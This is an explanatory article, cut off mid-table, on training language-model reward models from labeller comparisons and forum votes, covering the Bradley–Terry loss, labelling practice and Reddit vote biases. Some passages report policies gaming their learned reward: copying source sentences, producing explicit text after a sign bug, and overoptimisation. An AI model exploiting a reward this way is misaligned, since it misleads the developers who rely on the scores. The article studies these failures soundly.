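# Learning reward models for language from human comparisons and forum votes

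## How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a number that scores how good the output is. Developers use these scores to train language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They usually train the reward model on human choices. A person sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best one, and training pushes the chosen output's score above the scores of the others. The choices may come from paid labellers, readers' votes on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, or people using chatbots. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

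RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is now one of three main methods for turning a raw language model into a usable product. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Learning from preferences mostly handles qualities a program can't check, such as style.

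### Why people compare outputs

Summarising is a good example of a task with no reliable scoring formula. The best-known automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that ROUGE matched their labellers' choices only about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary model, and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from their improved one. Training a model to imitate human summaries avoids the need for a formula, but the imitation objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

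People can still recognise a good summary when they see one, and they can record that judgement as a mark out of ten or as a choice between summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried marks in an early version of their project and dropped them. At best, a mark carries more information than a choice, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and marks drifted as the language model improved and labellers got used to better text. When most marks were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Experiments on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as marks for training.

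Newer studies of images also favor comparisons over ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, people used a five-point scale very differently. One person gave 10% of the images a 1 or a 5, and another gave 81% of them one of those scores. Rankings from comparisons agreed somewhat better with the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings). *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found comparisons faster and more consistent, but it had only eight participants.

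A bare choice doesn't record how much better the winner was, so some projects ask labellers to mark the strength of their preference, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert notes that developers often discard the strength ratings and train on the choice alone.

### The three steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a backflip, which is hard to describe with a hand-written formula.

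Ziegler and colleagues carried the procedure over to language. It has three steps:

1. Developers take a set of prompts, have the starting language model write several outputs for each, and ask people to choose the best.
2. They fit a reward model to those choices.
3. They train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that turns a prompt into an output. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

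The second step is necessary because the third step requires far more scores than people could provide directly. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human answers per task, while their policy produced two million outputs during training. A reward model trained on the human answers can score all of those outputs. The developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process, which matters because the policy may now write text quite unlike anything people compared in the first round.

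Developers can also collect more comparisons from each labeller by asking for rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, ranked four to nine outputs at once. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. However, pairs from the same ranking are not independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training update.

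### From choices to scores

To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, and r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to output y. The exponential function is written exp, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives the shorter form on the right. So the chance that one output is chosen over the other depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

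Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt x, the output y_w that won and the output y_l that lost. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. The table shows what different gaps between the two rewards mean.

| Reward gap | Chance that people pick the higher-scored output | Odds | Loss if they do | Loss if they don't |
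|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each extra point in the gap between the two rewards multiplies the odds of the choice by e, about 2.7. Equivalently, the gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice.

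Suppose 100 people compare the same two outputs and 73 pick the first. Each answer pushes the gap between the outputs' scores wider or narrower, with a strength equal to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite answer. At a gap of 1, the 73 people widen it with a strength of 0.27 each and the other 27 narrow it with a strength of 0.73 each, so the effects cancel and the gap settles there. If all 100 people agreed, nothing would narrow the gap, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. This is one reason for caution about training too long, and Lambert reports that developers most commonly go through the data just once.

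This method assumes that people's preferences follow a consistent order, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences sometimes run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The formula also leaves something open. Say two outputs score 4 and 3. Add 100 to both and they score 104 and 103, but the gap is still 1 and the predicted preference rate is still 73%. In symbols, for any constant c,

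(r(x, y₁) + c) − (r(x, y₂) + c) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is on the reward scale. The shift c can also differ between prompts, since people only compare outputs for the same prompt, so a poem that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such shifts don't change the best policy either, because they change the reward of every possible output for a prompt by the same amount.

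Developers set the zero point of the reward scale by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with answers that labellers had written. A positive score then means roughly "better than the average reference text" rather than "good", since a wrong answer can win a comparison if the other answer is more wrong.

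### Building the reward model out of a language model

Judging text requires some grasp of language, so developers start from a trained language model. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into one score for each possible next piece of text. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list had 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary of possible pieces had 50,257 entries.

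To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to give one score instead of 50,257. The new weights start at random, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned from predicting text. Developers then use the network to score the prompt with the winning output and then with the losing output, and adjust the network to reduce the loss calculated from the two scores. Starting from a trained model greatly reduces the labelling needed. For simple tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 comparisons.

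### Training the policy without letting it drift

In the third step the policy could simply chase the highest score. Developers usually have it maximise a penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes output y for prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write some output, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the output loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

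The penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The reward model was trained on comparisons of ordinary outputs, and its scores on strange ones could be anything. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that always gave its single best-scoring answer would have moved a long way from the starting model. In Ziegler and colleagues' story task, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty kept it coherent.

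In one experiment without the penalty, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In another, a coding mistake reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only that, in fluent English. The penalty preserves the starting model's English but does not affect whether the reward is any good. It also does not rule out overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls.

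Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which drops the separate reward model. The best policy for the penalised reward has a known form, with π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so the reward gap between two outputs equals β times the difference in their values of log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]. Developers replace the reward gap in the logistic loss with this expression and train the language model on the same preference pairs.

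### Four things called noise

Whichever route developers take, they depend on labels from people who disagree with each other. The trained labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* picked the same output about 73% of the time. The word "noise", commonly used for the remaining disagreement, covers at least four different things, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces through decades of research on human labelling.

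Random errors have no consistent direction, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers pick the better option, so under this assumption even the best output has at most a 95% chance of winning a comparison. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which has no such limit, a slip on an obvious pair would count as strong evidence that the worse output is better.

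Labellers can also make more errors on hard comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and about 65% on the hardest, where the same well-trained policy had written both summaries. Bradley–Terry accounts for part of this, because it predicts a preference rate near 50% for two outputs of similar quality. It does worse when a comparison is hard for another reason. For example, one of two long proofs may contain a fatal mistake on its fourth page, which makes the other far better, but labellers who miss the mistake will still be guessing.

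Systematic bias consistently pushes labels towards a feature that the designer never wanted to reward. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seem to have favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, because copying is quick to check. Collecting more labels like these doesn't help, because the reward model just learns the bias more precisely. Researchers don't always distinguish systematic bias from random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models on graded preferences, simulates what it calls "systematic shift noise" by moving labels one level up or down with equal probability. These shifts tend to cancel out over many labels, unlike a real bias.

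Two careful readers can disagree about whether a joke is offensive, or whether a short answer is better than a thorough one, without either being mistaken. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of labeller disagreement, treats some of this variation as structure that a model could learn, since it follows from who the labellers are. Discussion can help distinguish these disagreements from errors. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that most of their differences were not deep, although people also give way to each other in discussions.

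A standard reward model can't distinguish firm disagreement between people from a weak preference they all share. The best-fitting gap between the two outputs' rewards is 1 whether 73% of people firmly prefer the first output and 27% firmly prefer the second, or everyone leans towards the first and picks it 73% of the time. Asking the same people twice would separate the two cases, but repeated labels cost money, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

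## Collecting comparisons from paid labellers

Developers collecting comparisons have to decide how many outputs to show at once, what to tell the labellers, whose outputs to compare, when to collect the labels and how to supervise the labellers. OpenAI researchers made these decisions twice for the same task, summarising Reddit posts. Their first attempt, in 2019, produced a model that mostly copied sentences. A year later they changed almost every decision and got much better results.

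### The decisions

Showing several outputs at once saves reading time. A labeller who has just read a long post can judge four summaries of it with little more effort than two, so Ziegler and colleagues showed four and asked for the best. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to this case. The chance of picking output b becomes

P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

where the sum runs over all four outputs. One such choice settles only three of the six pairs in a full ranking, those that include the winner, but it spares the labeller from putting the losers in order. Stiennon and colleagues went back to two summaries at a time and had labellers mark, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better.

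Instructions can be short when the task is simple. For one style task, Ziegler's team told labellers to pick the "most vividly descriptive" continuation of a story and to count only physical details. Summaries need longer instructions because their quality depends on several things. Stiennon's team listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity and matching the style. They told labellers there were no fixed rules for weighing one quality against another. In one of their examples, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her situation but attributes to her a doubt she never expressed, and the other is accurate but misses the point of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

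Because the policy soon writes differently from the starting model, developers also have to choose whose outputs to compare. Stiennon's team used a mixture and admit they did not plan it systematically. In about 28,000 of their roughly 65,000 comparisons, one of the two summaries was written by the Reddit user who wrote the post. The other summaries came from various models, including policies trained on earlier reward models. Some came from best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

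Developers can collect all the labels before training starts, or collect them continuously while the policy trains. They can also work in batches, labelling some outputs, training, and then labelling the new policy's outputs. Continuous collection keeps the reward model up to date but leaves little time to check the labels.

Supervising labellers can mean mixing test questions in with the real ones, or training the labellers and talking to them. Ziegler's team relied mostly on test questions, which the labelling company Scale AI ran, while Stiennon's team did much of the supervision themselves.

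### Copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues first tuned a language model for style. The model continued short book excerpts for about a sentence, and labellers picked either the happiest or the most descriptive of four continuations. People preferred a model tuned with only about 5,000 of these choices to the untuned one 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Neither using 20,000 choices nor collecting the labels continuously made a clear difference.

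Human labels also worked better than an automatic substitute. The team trained another policy to write text that a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews would rate as positive. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human labels 77% of the time, presumably because happy passages in stories don't read much like positive product reviews.

Summaries were harder, and the team used up to 60,000 four-way choices for each of two collections: Reddit posts with the users' own summaries, and CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with the sites' highlights. They collected the labels continuously and retrained the reward model 19 times as they did so. Labellers then compared the resulting policy with several alternatives.

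| Alternative | Labellers preferred the trained policy: Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| A model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row explains the other two. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It was selective about which sentences it copied. It copied the first three words of about 28% of all Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of those that opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". However, the untuned model also skipped these openings, so the reward model may not be the cause.

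Copying does help keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained policy's summaries from each collection and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For the model that imitated human summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so a policy could do well by copying true sentences from the source.

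But this doesn't explain why human-written summaries lost so badly. The researchers suspected the bias mentioned earlier, with some labellers mainly checking for copying because it was quick. Such a labeller can accept a copied sentence as accurate at once, but a good paraphrase takes longer to verify, so it loses. The reward model then learns to score copied text highly, and the policy copies more. The same bias favours the first three sentences of the article, which are entirely copied, over human summaries, which mostly paraphrase.

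The agreement rates fit this account. When two of the researchers picked the best of four outputs, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the labellers only 38% to 46% of the time (the paper's main text and appendix give different figures in this range). So the task was difficult even for the people who designed it, but the labellers also seem to have been judging something different from the researchers.

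Scale AI's quality checks did not catch the problem in time. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions used outputs from the untuned model, so they became distinguishable from the real work as the policy changed. Labels also went straight into training, so a bad labeller's answers could have shaped the reward model before anyone noticed.

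Continuous collection had other drawbacks. It tied labelling, reward training and policy training into one system, so a bug in any part stopped everything, and the researchers often had to separate the parts again to find the problem. Still, it seemed to help with summaries. About two thirds of the time, people preferred the continuously trained policy to one trained with the same number of labels, all on samples from the starting model. But these judges came from the same pool of labellers that had rewarded copying, which weakens the evidence. The paper proposed collecting labels in batches as a compromise.

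The researchers also doubted that more labels would fix an ambiguous task. Averaging many answers can reduce disagreement, but it doesn't help distinguish honest labellers from careless ones. They suggested instead asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people may disagree about whether a missing fact is worse than a clumsy sentence, but each can recognise that the other has found a real problem.

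### Training the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues still used comparisons but switched to collecting them in batches and supervised the labellers much more closely. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers. New labellers went through paid training and sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and paid them by the hour, which removes one incentive to rush.

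They also changed what labellers did before choosing, having them first read each summary without the original post and write down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that people tend not to notice once they have read the post, and made it harder to judge a summary just by matching its sentences to the post.

The researchers continued to supervise labellers throughout the project, answering questions in a shared chat room, holding office hours and sometimes discussing disagreements on video calls. They drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks from a shared pool so they could compare labellers. To check whether standards were drifting, they included in most batches some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an ordinary model. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

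On one set of comparisons that the researchers had also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, or to the team having selected and trained the labellers for agreement with researchers.

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries account for only part of the improvement.

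There is good evidence that the labellers had stopped rewarding copying for its own sake. On Reddit posts, the new labellers rated simple copying poorly, whereas Ziegler's labellers had preferred the first three sentences to everything else. On news, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the official highlights. In 20 of 143 cases, the copied sentences won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of these cases, often because the website's editors expected readers to have seen the headline, and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. The labellers' choices were mostly reasonable, and the highlights were poor summaries. That may also explain some of the 2019 result on news.

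Besides collecting better labels, Stiennon's team used larger models and started from one that already imitated human summaries. Ziegler's team had also tried that starting point, and it cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, so it probably accounts for some of the later improvement. Comparing the final model with the imitation model also doesn't show whether a labelling budget is better spent on comparisons or on example summaries. The imitation model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and the team could not afford to buy an equal amount of good example summaries.

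Collecting more comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy slowly. Each doubling of the data raised its accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 takes three doublings, which add a little over three points. At 64,000, the largest reward models were already approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller. If the trend continued, the next three points would take about half a million comparisons in total.

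### From summaries to any request

In 2022 two larger projects applied the method to open-ended requests, where a labeller might have to judge a poem, a business plan or an answer about medicine. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. They ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. The team told them to work out what the user wanted and to skip requests that were too unclear.

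With these requests, labellers had to be told whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first, because the two conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Summaries had mostly avoided this problem. The InstructGPT team told labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the team cared most about those. The reward model therefore learned from a somewhat different standard than the one used to judge the result. Even so, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

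The team also checked whether the model had learned only the tastes of its own labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, slightly below the 72.4% on the groups used for training, but all the groups came from the same hiring process.

Anthropic took a much looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose one and continued from there. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, reasoning that people who held interesting conversations would also be good judges, and hoped that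 variety would make up for lighter checking. At one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

This gave 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from policies that the team retrained about once a week for five weeks, a schedule close to the batched collection that Ziegler's team had recommended. People preferred the models from this process, although the researchers note that the workers were probably improving too.

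To collect harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so conversations kept getting worse and the data had few examples of handling a difficult request well. The researchers later recommended having workers choose the better reply. For the helpfulness data, they told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

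The agreement rates from these projects are hard to compare directly, because random guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The last column of the table corrects for this by placing each rate on a scale from chance (0%) to perfect agreement (100%). For example, 73% agreement on a choice between two outputs is 23 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 46%.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Distance from chance to perfect agreement |
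|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers (Reddit summaries) | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researcher and labeller | 38–46% | 25% | 17–28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researcher and labeller | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| InstructGPT: two of the labellers who made the training data | 73% | 50% | 45% |
| InstructGPT: two labellers from outside that group | 77% | 50% | 55% |
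| Bai and colleagues: researcher and worker | 63% | 50% | 26% |

The researchers in the two summary projects agreed with each other about equally well, but the labellers' agreement with them differed between the projects. Small gaps in the table mean little because the projects used different material, but Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about as poorly as Ziegler's labellers had with theirs. The Anthropic figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were harder than usual. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, so a model can learn something useful from many labels even when agreement on single labels is low.

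### Several labels per pair

Later projects put more work into each comparison. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged almost every pair of answers. Labellers could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. They couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. They also had to explain their choice in writing.

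Agreement among the raw labels was only moderate, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This measure corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. For example, suppose four people answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The three closest labels are −1, 2 and 3, but they span four points, so the pair is removed. Finally, the team removed pairs whose average label rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, with a kappa of 0.878.

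The higher figure describes the filtered data and is weak evidence of the labellers' reliability. Discarding the labels that disagree would raise kappa even if everyone had answered at random. Higher agreement may also not justify losing the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that less confident labels were worth keeping, and that leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't improve their reward model. But their labellers had already been trained and selected, so the finding may not apply to a less careful project.

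Wang and colleagues used the strength of each preference in training, multiplying the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether labellers rated the winner slightly better, better or much better. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, from 91.5% to 92.7%.

NVIDIA followed this with a dataset more than four times larger, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Ordinary chatbot requests made up less than half of the comparisons. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as software engineers for programming, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. They could search the web but could not use AI tools, which would have turned some of the human labels into AI labels without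 anyone knowing.

This project's team asked programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8% on a coding test that counted only correctness, barely better than guessing. The labels measured something different from the test, but they weren't necessarily wrong, since readable code matters in real work. Scale AI's labellers more often expressed strong preferences, while those at Translated, which handled the multilingual part, more often called an answer slightly better. The researchers couldn't tell whether this difference came from how the companies trained labellers or from easier prompts.

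### What people still label

AI models have also been making comparisons since at least 2023, when GPT-4 chose between answers for two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues gave three reasons for paying people instead. GPT-4 was right only 86% of the time on RewardBench, it tended to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it, and OpenAI's terms restricted commercial use of the data. They also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. The accuracy figure is dated because current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

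Much of the training of language models no longer needs preference labels. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or written marking criteria is now a standard stage of training. People may build these tasks and their tests instead of comparing outputs. In that study, training on software tasks raised the score of NVIDIA's model from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark.

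*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an earlier model in the series, describes how training combined the kinds of feedback. The main stage of reinforcement learning used 21 types of task, including mathematics, programming, safety and conversation. A second stage had the model fix real software problems and rewarded it according to whether the repaired program passed its tests. The last stage was RLHF, meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people.

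The reward model for that last stage learned from human comparisons in HelpSteer3, votes by users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and newer human preference data. It was a large language model that reasoned in words before scoring outputs, and the developers could give it written principles on matters such as safety. NVIDIA also used this reward model during the main stage, which it had not done for its previous model.

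*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes that previous model's reward model, which was trained on HelpSteer3, LMArena votes and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same mixture. In May 2025 Wang and colleagues estimated that judges which write out their reasoning need over 100 times as much computation per judgement as an ordinary reward model, and considered them impractical for most RLHF. By December NVIDIA was using one for RLHF. Other companies may rely on people more or less than NVIDIA does.

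Researchers also combine human and AI labels in a single reward model. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) started with 40,476 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and 77,016 pairs from Skywork, a collection that mixes human and AI labels. After cleaning, 96,855 pairs remained. Two AI models then scored both answers in 10,000 of these pairs on five qualities, producing 100,000 scores. Collecting these scores from specialists would have been slow and expensive.

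A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the answers to a particular prompt. For a question about a medicine, the criteria might be that the answer gives the right dose, mentions the main risks and is easy to follow. Rubrics make an AI judge's standards easier to inspect, but someone or something has to write them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found that a reward model can judge worse with a bad rubric than with none.

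Existing comparisons can be used to tell good rubrics from bad ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them, and rewards both when the judge picks the answer the dataset marks as preferred. Kawabata and Sugawara instead measure whether each rubric moves a reward model towards the recorded preference or away from it. They use the results to train a rubric writer and a judge that learns to ignore unhelpful rubrics. Neither method needs people to write rubrics, but both depend on the original preferences being right. If labellers preferred answers for a bad reason, a rubric based on the same reason will look good.

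*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares feedback from people and from an AI model on long research reports, which have no single correct answer. The researchers trained rubric writers with a reward based on human preferences, then added the AI model's quality scores and a format check to the reward. Rubric writers trained on all three predicted people's choices best, but those trained on human preferences alone came close.

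## Turning forum votes into comparisons

Paid comparisons are expensive, while people on Reddit and Stack Exchange have already voted on millions of answers for free. Each forum thread resembles a labelling task, with one question and several scored replies. But unlike a paid labeller, who reads both outputs before choosing, a forum user reads whichever replies the site displays, usually with their current scores, and votes up or down or not at all.

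Researchers who want preference pairs from forums have to look for pairs of replies where the difference in votes is hard to explain by anything except what readers preferred, because a higher vote count alone doesn't show that readers preferred a reply.

### What a vote total measures

A reply's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes. If V people read the reply, a share u of them upvote it and a share d downvote it, then

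net votes = V × (u − d)

The quality of a reply affects u and d, but V depends heavily on when the reply appeared and where the site placed it. Suppose 1,000 people read one reply, and 5% upvote it and 1% downvote it. It ends with 40 net votes. Another reply gets only 200 readers, of whom 10% upvote it and 1% downvote it, so it ends with 18. Ranking by net votes puts the second reply below the first, even though it received more than twice as many net votes per reader.

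A post's position on the page has a large effect on how many people notice it. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that replies posted early in a Reddit thread tend to attract more votes and more answers than later ones. These two effects reinforce each other on sites that sort by votes, because a reply with a few early votes moves up the page, where more people read it and vote on it.

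Even with equal numbers of readers, votes would not measure helpfulness alone. Stiennon's labellers had a list of six qualities to look for in a summary, but forum voters have no such list. A vote can reward a joke, a moving story or an opinion the voter shares. Gao and colleagues suggest that people often upvote to express agreement or appreciation when they don't want to write a reply.

The total also leaves out everyone who read the reply and didn't vote. About half of the users in *Consumers and Curators* voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. For 73% of the 41,540 posts that received a vote, the voter had opened neither the post nor its comments first. This figure probably overstates how often people vote on replies without reading them, since a reply's text is already on the page, while a post's content is often a click away from its headline.

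*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) measured how far these distortions move Reddit scores away from independent judgements. Players of an online game saw two images from the same section of Reddit, without their scores, and said which they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in only 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was much higher when the gap between the scores was extreme. The 68% is only a rough guide to how well votes would match independent judgements of text, because the players may have had different tastes from the original voters and images aren't answers to questions.

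### Experiments with arbitrary votes

A high score may attract more votes, but this is hard to tell from ordinary voting records. A reply with many early votes may keep getting votes because people copy earlier voters or because the reply is good. Researchers can separate these two causes by assigning early votes at random.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on an unnamed news-sharing site similar to Reddit. They gave 4,049 new comments an arbitrary upvote, gave 1,942 an arbitrary downvote and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Users then cast 308,515 further votes on these comments over five months.

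The arbitrary upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, according to MIT News, and raised the average final score by 25%. The arbitrary downvote had no clear effect on final scores, because other users' corrective upvotes cancelled out the further downvotes it attracted. The upvote's effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

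An arbitrary upvote could influence later votes by changing people's opinions or by attracting voters who were already more favourable. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence that it changed which kind of people voted. Changed opinions therefore explain at least part of the effect. Collecting more votes would not average out the effect, because later voters also see the score.

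The closest thing to a replication is an experiment on Reddit itself. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) had a program pick new posts and comments and give each an upvote, a downvote or nothing. It cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Glenski and Weninger: comments | Glenski and Weninger: posts |
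|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Unnamed, similar to Reddit | Reddit | Reddit |
| Number in the experiment | 101,281 | 96,486 | 93,019 |
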